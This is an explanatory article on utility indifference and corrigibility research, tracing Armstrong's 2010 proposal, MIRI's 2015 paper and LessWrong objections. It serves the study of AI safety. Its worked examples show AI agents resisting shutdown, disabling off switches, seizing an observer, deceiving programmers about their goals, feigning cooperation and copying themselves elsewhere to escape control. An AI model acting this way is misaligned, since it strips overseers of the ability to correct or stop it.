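# Utility indifference and the path from Oxford to MIRI's corrigibility research

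## Why an AI would resist being switched off, and who first worked on it

Utility indifference is a proposed method for making an artificial agent safe to shut down. The designer adjusts the agent's goals so that it expects to do equally well, by its own measure, whether or not someone switches it off, and so gains nothing by interfering. Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford proposed the idea in 2010. Five years later, he and three researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley studied a version of it in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), and reported that no proposal they knew of met all their requirements for a safe off switch. An agent's incentive to resist shutdown follows from a standard model of how goal-directed agents choose, and does not depend on a survival instinct.

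### Expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent seldom knows for sure what an action will lead to, it compares actions by their expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is. An expected utility maximiser takes whichever action has the highest expected utility.

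Take a chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. It will win 10 games today, and another 100 over the coming weeks if it is still running. It puts the chance that its operators will switch it off tonight at 50 per cent. If it simply plays on, its expected utility is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 110 = 60.

The robot could instead spend part of the day disabling the switch and win two fewer games today. It would then win 8 games today and 100 later, for a certain total of 108, so it disables the switch.

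The agent's choice depends only on how the outcomes compare. If 1,000 is added to the utility of every outcome, the two actions score 1,060 and 1,108, and the agent makes the same choice as before. Soares and colleagues note that adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the agent's preferences. Adding a constant to only some outcomes can change them, and utility indifference relies on this.

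The usual reason given for expecting an advanced AI to behave this way is a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Roughly, an agent whose choices are not consistent with maximising any utility function can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation, illustrated this with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, using up time and fuel without reaching anywhere they like better. He argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would tend to remove such flaws.

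### From a goal to a reason to resist

The robot resists shutdown whenever p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance of shutdown, V is the utility it expects from continuing to run, and c is the utility it would lose by making shutdown impossible. In the example, p × V is 50 games and c is 2. The robot would still give up two games to disable the switch if the chance of shutdown were only 3 per cent.

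The rule applies equally to goals other than chess. V could stand for paperclips made or patients cured, as long as the agent can do more for its goal by running than by sitting idle. The rule has no term for survival. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes this point about an agent built to produce smiles or paperclips: it resists because it expects fewer of them once it is off. The rule also shows when the argument fails. An agent whose task ends tonight has a V of zero. One that cannot connect the switch with its future results has no reason to touch it, and c may be too high for one with no easy way to interfere.

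Changing the agent's goal raises the same difficulty as stopping it. Suppose the operators plan to leave the chess robot running but reprogram it to play draughts. The robot evaluates that plan with its current utility function, which doesn't count draughts victories as wins, so reprogramming would lose it the same 100 games as shutdown. This is true even if the robot understands that its makers always meant it to play draughts. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximises one utility function and then learns that its programmers intended another. By default it still has an incentive to prevent the change, because its current function rates the change poorly, and that can give it reason to deceive the programmers about which goal it has.

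Omohundro listed three exceptions in which an agent would alter its own utility function. The function might refer to itself in an odd way, or part of it might take up more storage than it is worth. In the third case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and let its rivals see this as a deterrent. In the last two cases, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves the goals it already has, which is little help to an operator who thinks those goals are wrong.

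### Where the argument came from

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave the argument the form that most later authors cite. In it, Steve Omohundro, of Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include improving themselves, protecting their utility functions, protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The chess robot is his example. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the case to a single conditional, that if the robot's goal is to play good chess, and being off means no chess, then it should try to stay on. Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, though members of his lecture audiences had stood up red in the face to object.

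Eliezer Yudkowsky had by then made the point about goals, in defence of the idea that a friendly AI is possible. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) answered people who thought a friendly AI impossible because a powerful enough system would rewrite its code and break any constraint. He replied that the ability to change one's motives is not a motive to change them. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, since he currently prefers that other people not die. This stability is useful if the designers have given the AI the right goals, but it also makes any mistake in those goals harder to correct.

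Bostrom gave the argument its most careful statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The first two aims on his list are self-preservation and "goal-content integrity" (keeping one's final goals unaltered). He thought goal-content integrity was more fundamental for software, because a program that can copy itself may have little reason to care about any particular copy, provided that something with its goals carries on.

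Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner tug of the kind people feel and sometimes overcome. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, he observed, and yet people with very different aims in life all do it to stay out of trouble. The comparison suits the off switch well. (*Corrigibility* attributes the phrase "goal-content integrity" to Omohundro. It is a section heading in Bostrom's paper, while Omohundro's own abstract speaks of systems protecting their utility functions from modification.)

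Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh assessed the argument in *AI prediction case study 5*, a paper for the AGI-12 conference. They separated a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with these drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. They judged the weak claim nearly certain, but thought the strong claim rested on further assumptions. Humans are evidence against the strong claim, since they are not expected utility maximisers and many of them avoid self-improvement or powerful careers. An agent that did not start out as a maximiser might decide that becoming one was dangerous, because maximisers sacrifice everything outside their utility function for the smallest gain within it. The threat of exploitation is also weak for an agent that only ever loses small amounts.

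A reader replied to one of these points under the post, arguing that someone who gives up a little rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as the theory would predict. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a given AI will be a maximiser in the first place. The three authors ended by treating Omohundro's agent as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, which a designer can use to work out how a particular system would differ from it. The research on utility indifference uses the model in much the same way. Its results are about expected utility maximisers, and they apply to other machines only to the extent that those machines choose as maximisers do.

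### The two institutes

The work on utility indifference took place at two organisations, and Omohundro belonged to neither. One was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The *FHI Final Report* describes a multidisciplinary group, drawing on philosophy, computer science and mathematics among other fields, which Bostrom founded in 2005 for an initial three years. It closed in April 2024 after what its parting statement called "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university's philosophy faculty, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The other was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI (2013) announced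 the new name on 30 January of that year. Singularity University had acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two bodies had agreed on a name change to prevent confusion. MIRI also said the new name suited its shift towards more technical research. Documents from before 2013 therefore call MIRI the Singularity Institute.

Five people matter most to the story. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded and led FHI, where Armstrong was a researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at MIRI, according to the author note in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). *Corrigibility* lists Nate Soares as first author and Benja Fallenstein as second. Both worked at MIRI, and Soares became its executive director in 2015, the year the paper came out, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

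### Why a stop routine is not enough

A programmer can give an ordinary program an off switch by writing a routine that halts everything when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues agree that this is straightforward for simple agents. It becomes difficult when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the routine, blocking the button, talking its operators out of pressing it, or building another agent that has no button.

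Arbital illustrates the first of these with an agent whose code searches for ways to make paperclips. Its programmers add a function that suspends the agent when someone presses a switch, but the agent still judges its options only by how many paperclips they produce. Once it understands its own code well enough to predict what the new function does, it can see that the function will reduce the number of paperclips. If it can edit its code, deleting the function scores better than keeping it, and hiding the deletion from the operators may score better still. Arbital calls code "reflectively consistent" if, by its own goals, it has no reason to change itself. Adding a shutdown function without changing the agent's goals makes the agent inconsistent, and an inconsistent agent will change its code to remove the inconsistency when it gets the chance.

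Omohundro discussed using barriers to keep an agent away from its own code and so stop it from improving itself, but he was not hopeful. A system that gains by self-modification will treat an operating-system barrier as one more problem to solve. If it has a built-in revulsion to editing its source code, it might build a proxy to run the modified computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of the original code and make its changes there. He may have underrated how much a good barrier can do against a system of limited ability, but this section is concerned with the case his argument assumes, an agent clever enough to find a way round.

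The agent's goals must therefore include shutting down when instructed. An agent whose utility function favours halting after a button press would keep its stop routine, and would write one if it had none.

### Why penalties invite a search for loopholes

The obvious next step is to leave the main goal alone and subtract utility for bad behaviour, but each penalty discourages only one way of avoiding shutdown and leaves the chess robot's reason for avoiding it intact. A penalty of 500 games makes disabling the switch a terrible choice. The robot still expects to lose 50 games to shutdown (half of 100), so it will give up some games to save them another way. If it can talk the operators into leaving it on by giving up five games, its total is 105, well above the 60 it expects from playing on. A penalty for lying then gives it reason to look for statements that are true but misleading.

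Soares and colleagues argue against relying on a list of penalties for deception, manipulation, blocking the shutdown button and building successors without one. A penalty for deception, they argue, gives the agent a reason to search for exotic ways of influencing its programmers that fall outside the formal definition of "deception". They think programmers have already made a mistake if they set a computer searching for ways to harm them, even if the search is likely to fail. They compare this to a toaster that burns the bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

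This objection is a judgement about sound engineering and doesn't establish what penalties can achieve. Engineers install safeguards against failures they could not design out, and a penalty that covers the easiest forms of resistance might well work on a weak agent. The objection is stronger for a more capable agent, because its makers have to foresee every way it could find to resist. Soares and colleagues therefore ask for a system that never has an incentive to resist.

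Instead of blocking the resistance, a designer could try to remove the reason for it. This looks easy in the chess example. The designer credits the robot with 100 extra games only if the operators switch it off. Playing on is then worth 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 110 = 110 games, while disabling the switch is still worth 108, so the robot would give up two games for nothing by disabling it. The calculation works because the example specifies in advance how much the robot would lose by being switched off. A designer working with a capable agent in the real world doesn't have that figure, and Arbital credits Armstrong's 2010 report with the first technical proposal for supplying it.

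## Armstrong's 2010 proposal to make an AI ignore its detonator

To make the chess robot indifferent to its switch, its designer had to know in advance that shutdown would lose it 100 games. Armstrong proposed calculating that loss from the agent's own utility function. If an attempt to destroy the agent sometimes fails at random, the cases where it fails show how well the agent would have done by surviving. The designer can then add the difference to the agent's utility in the cases where the attempt succeeds.

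He put this forward in two short texts. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* was a post on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, and *Utility indifference* was a five-page technical report for FHI (Armstrong, 2010). The post went up in the first half of September 2010. The LessWrong Wiki's chronological list, *Less Wrong/2010 Articles*, places it straight after the month's first two regular threads and well before a thread that GreaterWrong's archive of the forum dates to 15 September. FHI's list of publications gives only a year for the report, but the post probably came first. It describes a first attempt, an objection from Bostrom and a repair, while the report contains only the repaired version. Armstrong also told a reader in the comments that the report was his most recent version of the idea.

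### The observer and the button

Armstrong imagines an AI whose motivations its makers don't fully understand. They want it to cooperate, and want to be able to destroy it if it doesn't, so they have someone wait with a finger on a detonator. The detonator alone does little good, because the AI can hide what it is doing or plan to seize the detonator first. For this premise, he cites Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* and a then-forthcoming paper on "Oracle AI" (AI that only answers questions) by Armstrong, Bostrom, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg. He cites Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* for the assumption that the AI would have a utility function.

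In the post's numerical version of the scenario, the observer will press a button in an hour if they see the AI trying to take over. The button starts a quantum measurement, X, which comes out as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise. Explosives destroy the AI if X is 1, and nothing happens if X is 0.

The AI can cooperate, in which case business goes on as usual. It can defect after first dealing with the observer, whether physically, psychologically or by distraction. Or it can defect and leave the observer alone. A takeover might also fail for reasons unrelated to the explosives. Armstrong puts that risk at 2 per cent if the AI deals with the observer first and 1 per cent if it doesn't, because the extra step could also go wrong.

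He leaves p and the utilities open. Suppose that control is worth 100 to the AI, that explosion and failure are each worth 0, and that the detonator works 99.9 per cent of the time. Seizing the observer and then defecting has an expected utility of 0.98 × 100 = 98. If the AI ignores the observer, it gets past the ordinary risks 99 per cent of the time, but the explosives then stop it in all but one case in a thousand:

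0.99 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.099.

So the AI seizes the observer. Now change a single number, and make explosion worth 100 as well. Ignoring the observer is then worth

0.99 × (0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 100) = 99,

while seizing the observer is still worth 98. The AI goes ahead with its takeover and leaves the button alone.

| | Seize the observer, then defect | Defect and ignore the observer |
|---|---|---|
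| AI gains control | 98% | 0.099% |
| Explosives destroy the AI | 0% | 98.901% |
| Takeover fails for another reason | 2% | 1% |
| Expected utility if explosion is worth 0 | 98 | 0.099 |
| Expected utility if explosion is worth 100 | 98 | 99 |

For the makers, the chance of losing control has fallen from 98 per cent to about one in a thousand. If the AI valued an explosion at 0, it would ignore the observer only if the detonator worked less than about 1 per cent of the time. With an explosion valued at 100, it ignores the observer whatever p is, so the makers can build as reliable a detonator as they like without giving the AI more reason to disable it.

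The change does not make the AI cooperate. If business as usual is worth 50 to it, it defects both before and after the change. If business as usual is worth 98.5, the change turns a cooperative AI into one that defects, because the value of its best takeover plan rises from 98 to 99. The AI now counts its own destruction as equal to success, so the explosives no longer deter it and only give the people outside a way to stop it.

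The result also depends on the one-point gap between the two plans. An AI that is indifferent to the explosives has no reason to avoid the observer either, and would seize the observer if doing so made the takeover easier. Armstrong allows for this in the report, claiming only that the AI will "most likely" leave the explosives alone, since the simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. The method stops the AI from adapting to one particular countermeasure. In *The germ of an idea*, Armstrong later described it as a partial way round the problem that an intelligent AI adapts to whatever countermeasures people take.

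### Why the detonator has to fail now and then

The quantum measurement looks unnecessary in this example, because the designer could install explosives that always go off, give explosion a utility of 100 and get the same behaviour. Armstrong accepts that this would work in the toy case, but in general, matching the utility of explosion to that of control requires knowing how much the AI values control. A designer who knew that would do better to lower that value and leave out the explosives. Armstrong intends the method for an AI whose utility function is too complicated for its makers to understand, and whose makers can't say exactly which outcomes count as defection.

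A real takeover could also end in many ways, each with a different utility, and it isn't clear which one the utility of an explosion should match. Telling the AI to act as if there were no explosives doesn't help much, because someone has to specify what the world without explosives would be like. Telling it to treat X = 1 as if it were X = 0 is much simpler, because this refers only to an instrument reading, and nobody has to define "defection", "control" or "human". Both readings can really occur, so the AI's existing utility function and beliefs already imply how well it would do after a 0.

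### Bostrom's objection to the first version

Armstrong's first filter (his word for the change to the utility function) used one average for each reading. Let EU0 be the AI's expected utility across all the worlds where X comes out as 0, and EU1 its expected utility across all those where X comes out as 1. The filter leaves the first group of worlds as they are. Each world W in the second group gets the new utility

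U(W) − EU1 + EU0.

Both groups now have the same average, so the AI seems to have no preference between the two readings.

Bostrom pointed out that new information could upset this balance. Armstrong illustrates the flaw with four equally likely worlds. X is 0 in W0 and W0′, and 1 in W1 and W1′. One can think of W0 and W1 as worlds where some plan of the AI's is going well when X is measured, and W0′ and W1′ as worlds where the plan has already failed.

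| World | Reading of X | Original utility | After the first filter | After the repaired filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| W0′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| W1′ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The original averages are 1 for a 0 and 0 for a 1, so the first filter adds 1 to both W1 and W1′. The AI then learns, before the measurement, that its plan is going well, which rules out the two primed worlds. A 0 is now worth 2 to it and a 1 is worth only 1, so it again has a reason to keep the explosives from going off. If it instead learns that its plan has failed, a 0 is worth 0 and a 1 is worth 1, so it has a reason to set off the explosives itself.

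Armstrong considered fixing this by pairing each world where the explosives go off with one particular world where they don't, but he saw no sensible way to choose the pairs, because worlds keep diverging after the measurement. He asks whether one should use the number of humans or the number of paperclips to match a world in which the AI was destroyed with one in which it came to dominate.

He avoided the difficulty by sorting worlds according to their past. Worlds go into the same group if they share a history up to the moment of the measurement, whatever happens in them later, and the filter then equalises the averages within each group. In the example, W0 and W1 form one group and W0′ and W1′ the other. The correction adds 2 to W1 and nothing to W1′. If the AI now learns that its plan is going well, both readings are worth 2, and if it learns that the plan has failed, both are worth 0.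 (In the post, a group consists of worlds that no observation by the AI could tell apart before X. The report's version requires them to have the same history, a difference that came up again when readers tried to break the scheme.)

### The definition and the proof

Armstrong states this repaired filter formally. He writes u for the AI's original utility function and E for a set of possible worlds that share one history up to X. E1 is the part of E where X is 1, and E0 is the part where X is 0. U(E1) is the AI's expected utility if it were certain to be in E1, and U(E0) is the same for E0.

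The new utility function, v, follows three rules:

- where the measurement never takes place, v = u;
- where X = 0, v = u;
- where X = 1, v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The correction term is U(E0) − U(E1), the amount the AI would lose if the explosives went off instead of failing, given everything that has happened so far. For the chess robot, let X = 1 mean that its operators switch it off tonight. Then U(E1) is 10 games and U(E0) is 110, so the correction is 100 games, the number the designer previously had to know in advance.

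The proof of indifference has two parts. Write V for averages of the new function v, just as U stands for averages of u. Nothing has changed in E0, so V(E0) = U(E0). In E1, every world has had the same constant added to its utility, and this moves the average by that constant:

V(E1) = U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0).

The two averages are therefore equal for every history E.

The second part deals with Bostrom's objection. The AI learns things before the measurement, and each thing that it learns rules out some worlds. But the worlds in E are identical up to X, so any evidence that rules out one of them before X rules out all of them. Each history either survives whole or disappears whole, and in every one that survives V(E1) still equals V(E0). The AI's expected utility for such a history is

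p × V(E1) + (1 − p) × V(E0) = U(E0).

Since p has cancelled out, the AI makes the same decisions before the measurement whatever the value of p. (At the end of his own proof, Armstrong gives the probability of X = 0 as p − 1. That would be a negative number, and it should be 1 − p.)

The last equation means that the AI judges every plan by U(E0), which is how well the plan would turn out if the detonator failed. Its beliefs remain accurate, and if asked for the chance of an explosion, it could correctly answer 99.9 per cent. But if it were offered a bet that pays 10 units of utility if X = 1 and loses 1 unit if X = 0, it would decline, whereas an ordinary maximiser would accept. The correction term cancels whatever the AI would win in the worlds where X = 1, leaving only the loss of 1. In the discussion under *utility indifference 2010 by fhi researcher*, a later LessWrong post that linked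 to the report, a commenter who appears to be Armstrong likewise explained that the AI acts as if someone had convinced it that the detonator would never trigger, but without holding any false belief.

### Who sorts the worlds into histories

Applying the formula requires sorting possible worlds by their history up to X. Armstrong doubted that humans could do this. He expected the AI to be much better at it, but thought that leaving it to the AI could be dangerous, especially while the AI was still improving itself and its understanding of the world.

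His partial answer is a lemma showing that a rough sorting gives correct results on average. Let S be a collection of histories, with S1 the part where X = 1 and S0 the part where X = 0. Because X is independent of everything before it, a fraction p of each history's probability goes into S1 and 1 − p into S0, so the histories have the same relative weights in both parts. Since V(E1) = V(E0) for each history E, the weighted averages are also equal, and V(S1) = V(S0).

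The report's proof reaches this result despite two slips. Armstrong sets P(S0) equal to P(S1) × (p − 1)/p, where the factor should be (1 − p)/p. He also inverts the ratio when he converts the probabilities of the X = 1 worlds into those of the X = 0 worlds. He makes this second mistake in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

The four worlds in Bostrom's objection show how the lemma is useful. The first filter gave W1 and W1′ a utility of 1 each, and the repaired filter gave them 2 and 0, which also average 1. The rough values are harmless as long as the AI can't tell the two histories apart. Once it can, it has to switch to the finer values, and the lemma guarantees that the switch won't make its earlier calculations wrong.

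Armstrong saw a second use in checking the AI from outside. Even if its makers have only a crude version of its utility function that humans can understand, they can sort worlds into whatever coarse groups they can distinguish and see whether V(S1) equals V(S0) in each. If the two differ, something has gone wrong with the filter. The check is modest because it assumes that the crude version is faithful to the real one, but the makers can run it without understanding everything the AI values.

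### Why X should be a quantum event

X could in principle be any uncertain event. Armstrong's examples include a coin toss and the future value of the stock market, but he recommends a quantum measurement for two reasons.

One condition is that p should stay constant. The lemma fails if X = 1 is more likely after some histories than after others. Suppose two histories are equally likely, one worth 2 to the AI and the other worth 0, and the probability that X = 1 is 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. Most of the worlds in S1 then come from the good history and most of those in S0 from the bad one, so V(S1) is 1.8 while V(S0) is 0.2. The filter works properly within each history, but an outside check on all the worlds together would wrongly indicate that it had failed.

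The other reason concerns the formula itself. To find U(E0), the AI takes the utility of each world in E0 multiplied by its probability, adds these up, and divides by the total probability of E0. If the detonator fails one time in a thousand and survival is worth 100, this comes to

(0.001 × 100) / 0.001 = 100.

The answer would still be 100 if the detonator failed one time in a billion. If it can never fail, however, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. The AI would have to correct the utility of worlds that are possible by using the average utility of worlds that are not, and this average doesn't exist. (Armstrong describes the zero on top as the utility of X = 1. He must mean X = 0, since those are the worlds that have become impossible.)

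An AI could run into this problem if X were uncertain only because the AI lacked information. For example, if its makers tossed a coin in advance and sealed it in a box, a capable AI might learn from camera footage or the sound of the toss that X = 0 was impossible. Its behavior would then depend on how its programmers wrote the division, which Armstrong calls an extra point of possible failure. A quantum measurement would avoid this because it has no result to discover beforehand. Armstrong thought a coin toss in a chaotic environment might also work.

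The makers therefore want p to be very close to 1, so that the explosives are reliable, but the AI must never estimate p to be exactly 1.

### What Armstrong claimed about self-improvement

An AI that can rewrite itself might also rewrite its utility function and lose the filter. In the post, Armstrong was fairly hopeful that the filter would survive. A designer can add it to any utility function without knowing what that function contains. The result is still a utility function, so the AI remains an expected utility maximiser and lacks the kind of inconsistency that Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove.

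Armstrong states the argument more precisely in the report, where he calls the filter F, so that v = F(u). Applying F a second time changes nothing, because V(E1) and V(E0) are already equal and the correction term is zero. He calls any utility function that F leaves unchanged "F-invariant", and every such function is indifferent to X. He says it "feels evident" that an AI with one F-invariant function will only replace it with another. In the later LessWrong discussion, a commenter who appears to be Armstrong gave the simple reason that an AI that doesn't care whether the explosives go off has no motive to build successors that do care.

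This is an intuition that the report does not prove. Armstrong gives an exception in which another agent swears to blow up any AI with an F-invariant utility function, which would give the AI a good reason to get rid of the filter. He had also noted in the post that indifference is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, since by design it leaves an AI with weaknesses that its rivals don't share.

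He also warns that an AI could keep the filter and still defeat its purpose by raising the value of defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place, which the filter doesn't affect. In the example of the observer and the button, the AI might come to value control at 200 if nobody ever presses the button, while still valuing both an explosion and control after a failed detonation at 100. Seizing the observer would then be worth 0.98 × 200 = 196, compared with 99 for ignoring them. The AI would be as indifferent to X as before, but it would seize the observer to prevent X.

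Armstrong suggested coding the filter centrally, separate from the rest of the utility function, so that people could verify it. He thought an AI that started out with the filter would have difficulty dropping it while fooling its makers. He ended by warning that "great care must be used to maintain indifference with a self-improving AI."

### One utility function and no instructions for shutting down

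Armstrong's proposal has a single utility function, u, and a correction to it. It does not give the AI a separate goal of shutting down safely, which Soares and colleagues included in their version five years later. The makers destroy the AI, and the plan does not depend on what the AI wants to happen afterwards.

This omission is serious because the correction removes any incentive to prepare for an explosion, even if u gives some weight to preparing. Suppose the AI could spend an hour making its machinery safe in case the explosives go off. Doing so would raise U(E1), the average utility of the worlds with an explosion. But the correction subtracts U(E1), so V(E1) stays equal to U(E0), and the AI gains nothing by preparing and would run a power station right up to the explosion as if it were going to be there the next day.

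The AI's indifference also ends once X is measured. If X comes out as 1, v differs from u only by a constant, which doesn't affect the AI's choices. The scheme therefore depends on the explosion destroying the AI, because an AI that survived in some damaged form would go back to pursuing u and would have the usual reasons to resist a second attempt that the filter didn't cover.

Armstrong thought his idea had better uses than the detonator. In his reply in the later discussion, he conceded that the scheme is "nothing like a complete solution" and suggested subtler applications, such as making an Oracle AI indifferent to the consequences of its answers. He sketched how this might work in comments under his own post. The Oracle sends each answer through a channel where a quantum process has a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone reads it. The filter then gives the worlds where people read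 the answer the same expected utility as those where it was erased. The Oracle therefore chooses its words as if nobody would see them, and has nothing to gain from manipulating the reader.

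## The first objections on LessWrong, 2010–2012

Readers questioned the scheme in the comments under Armstrong's September 2010 post, and again when another LessWrong user linked to his report. Some had misread which worlds the filter compares, and their objections can be answered from the formula. Others accepted the formula but doubted that it would make anyone safer.

### A false belief with the same effect

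One commenter under the 2010 post had trouble picturing what a filtered AI would do, until they realised that it acts as if it were certain X will come out as 0. They therefore proposed leaving the utility function alone and changing the AI's prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with before it sees any evidence. Let S1 be all the worlds where X comes out as 1, and S0 all those where it comes out as 0. The new prior gives every world in S1 a probability of zero, and multiplies the probability of every world in S0 by

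P(S0 or S1) / P(S0),

which keeps the total at 1.

In the example of the observer and the button, an AI that defected and ignored the observer had a 98.901 per cent chance of being blown up and a 0.099 per cent chance of gaining control. The new prior sets the first probability to zero and multiplies the second by 1,000. The AI now gives itself a 99 per cent chance of gaining control, so the plan is worth 99, the same as when the designer changed the utility of an explosion.

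Armstrong agreed that the effect was the same, but he didn't want the AI to believe something false. A developing superintelligence might work out that people had tampered with its prior, and why, and conclude that the tampering made it less effective. Since it would still prefer a 0 to a 1, it might then change the prior back. This last step is doubtful, because an AI that gives X = 1 a probability of exactly zero expects no benefit from preparing for it, and therefore none from correcting its prior.

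He had a better reason for cases where the AI survives the measurement. The result is nearly always X = 1, and an AI with the altered prior would then have to learn from an event it had thought impossible. The usual rule for updating probabilities would require it to divide by zero. An AI with a filtered utility function would avoid this problem because it would already have expected X = 1.

In a later discussion, a commenter argued that if changing probabilities and changing utilities lead to the same action in every case, it is unlikely that only one of them is dangerous, and asked for a case where they differ. Someone, apparently Armstrong, replied that changing one probability means changing every other probability that depends on it, whereas changing utilities leaves the probabilities consistent. He added that changing the prior might avoid this problem and be equivalent to changing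 utilities.

Another reply that seems to be his does give a case, though it involves a partial adjustment. Suppose the designers want an AI to act as if a fair coin had a two-thirds chance of landing heads. If they set its prior to two-thirds, the AI will study the coin and its estimate will drift back to a half. If they instead double the utility of every world where the coin lands heads, then heads has a weight of 0.5 × 2 = 1 in its calculations and tails a weight of 0.5. The ratio stays at two to one however much the AI learns about the coin. (A prior of zero doesn't drift in this way, since no evidence can raise it.)

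The methods also differ if p varies between histories. In the earlier example, p was 0.9 in the good history and 0.1 in the bad one. The filter gives the whole prospect a value of 1. The altered prior keeps only the worlds where X = 0, most of which belong to the bad history, and gives a value of 0.2. Armstrong's requirement that p be constant excludes this case, so the commenter was right that, for the detonator, the behaviour before the measurement is identical. In *The germ of an idea*, Armstrong described indifference as often equivalent to having incorrect beliefs, but less fragile.

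One commenter made a cruder suggestion, to tell the AI that nothing will destroy it, but immediately saw that the AI might then assume no meteor would ever hit the Earth. The AI might also give everyone an off switch to make them feel in control, without realising that somebody would soon press one. Armstrong's version avoids the meteor problem because it refers only to one quantum event, not to everything that might destroy the AI.

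### Other ways of stopping the AI

The most damaging objection relied on that narrowness. The commenter who had proposed the altered prior pointed out that an AI that was certain the explosives would fail would still have reason to avoid alarming the observer, who might telephone the power plant or press some other button the AI didn't know about. It would appear cooperative until it had enough power to survive anything people could do, and by then its failure to allow for the explosives would make little difference.

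The numbers in Armstrong's example support this. Ignoring the observer is worth 99 to the AI, only slightly more than the 98 for seizing them. Suppose an alarmed observer could also cut the power, an outcome the AI values at 0. If the power cut has more than about a 1 per cent chance of working, ignoring the observer is worth less than 98, so the AI seizes them instead.

Armstrong conceded much of this. He thought the explosives might still make some difference, since the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, giving people time, but he agreed that they weren't an ideal example. In the later discussion of the report, a commenter who appears to be Armstrong said the detonator would be like an inert lump to the AI. The AI would go for the nuclear missiles or the president, and the person in the shed with the explosives would be low on its list, and so might have time to react.

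He also suggested that the makers could restore the deterrent that the filter removes by adding a second batch of explosives, as separate as possible from the first, and leaving the AI caring about those. But whoever guards the second batch would be looking for the same signs of defection. The AI would have good reason to hide them, and the person at the first detonator wouldn't see them either.

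Another commenter in that discussion thought the AI might move its mainframe or the explosives, or upload itself to the internet to use the computing power there. The filter doesn't prevent this, because it removes only the AI's incentive to escape the explosion. The AI still has an incentive to gain computing power, and a copy it made in another country for that reason would survive the explosion.

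### Dying after losing the lottery

Several readers thought an indifferent AI would get itself killed. One took the scheme to mean that the AI would value being killed as much as whatever else it might do. On that reading, an AI that broke ties at random would have a 99 per cent chance of arranging its own death within seven decisions.

The same critic then imagined an AI that gets 10 units of utility for curing cancer. It has an 80 per cent chance of finding a cure, and a 90 per cent chance of frightening its operators into setting off the explosives. On the critic's reading, trying for the cure is worth 8 and provoking the operators is worth 9. Armstrong replied that the AI gets nothing from the operators' decision to kill it. If they do decide to, a successful explosion is worth what a failed one would have been. An AI that survived a failed explosion would still have an 80 per cent chance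 of curing cancer, so being blown up is worth 8 as well, and provoking the operators gains it nothing. The critic accepted this. (The answer assumes that operators whose explosives had failed would let the AI carry on as before. If they would then interfere with its work, it has a reason not to provoke them.)

A harder version came up under the 2010 post. A commenter imagined being indifferent to dying and having the chance to play a lottery, with a 99 per cent chance of losing, worth −1, and a 1 per cent chance of winning, worth 99. Playing is worth

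0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0,

the same as not playing. Now suppose the player also commits to dying if they lose. They survive only in the worlds where they have won, so the average utility of surviving is 99. If indifference gives the worlds where they die that same average, the whole policy is worth 99. An AI could apparently turn any long shot into a certainty in this way, and would want to.

The objector was first told that killing yourself after losing is worth the same as losing and living, so it gains you nothing. This didn't satisfy them, because their player commits before the draw, when both outcomes are still possible. They restated the case to fit the formula. The player builds an agent to enter a lottery drawn at 11 pm, with instructions to try to kill the player if the ticket loses and otherwise to wire over the winnings at 1 am. The player then observes nothing until midnight,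 when they learn whether anyone has tried to kill them, which is the event to which they are indifferent. Before midnight the winning and losing worlds look the same to the player, so the post's definition seems to put them all into one group. In nearly all the worlds in that group where nobody tried to kill the player, the ticket won.

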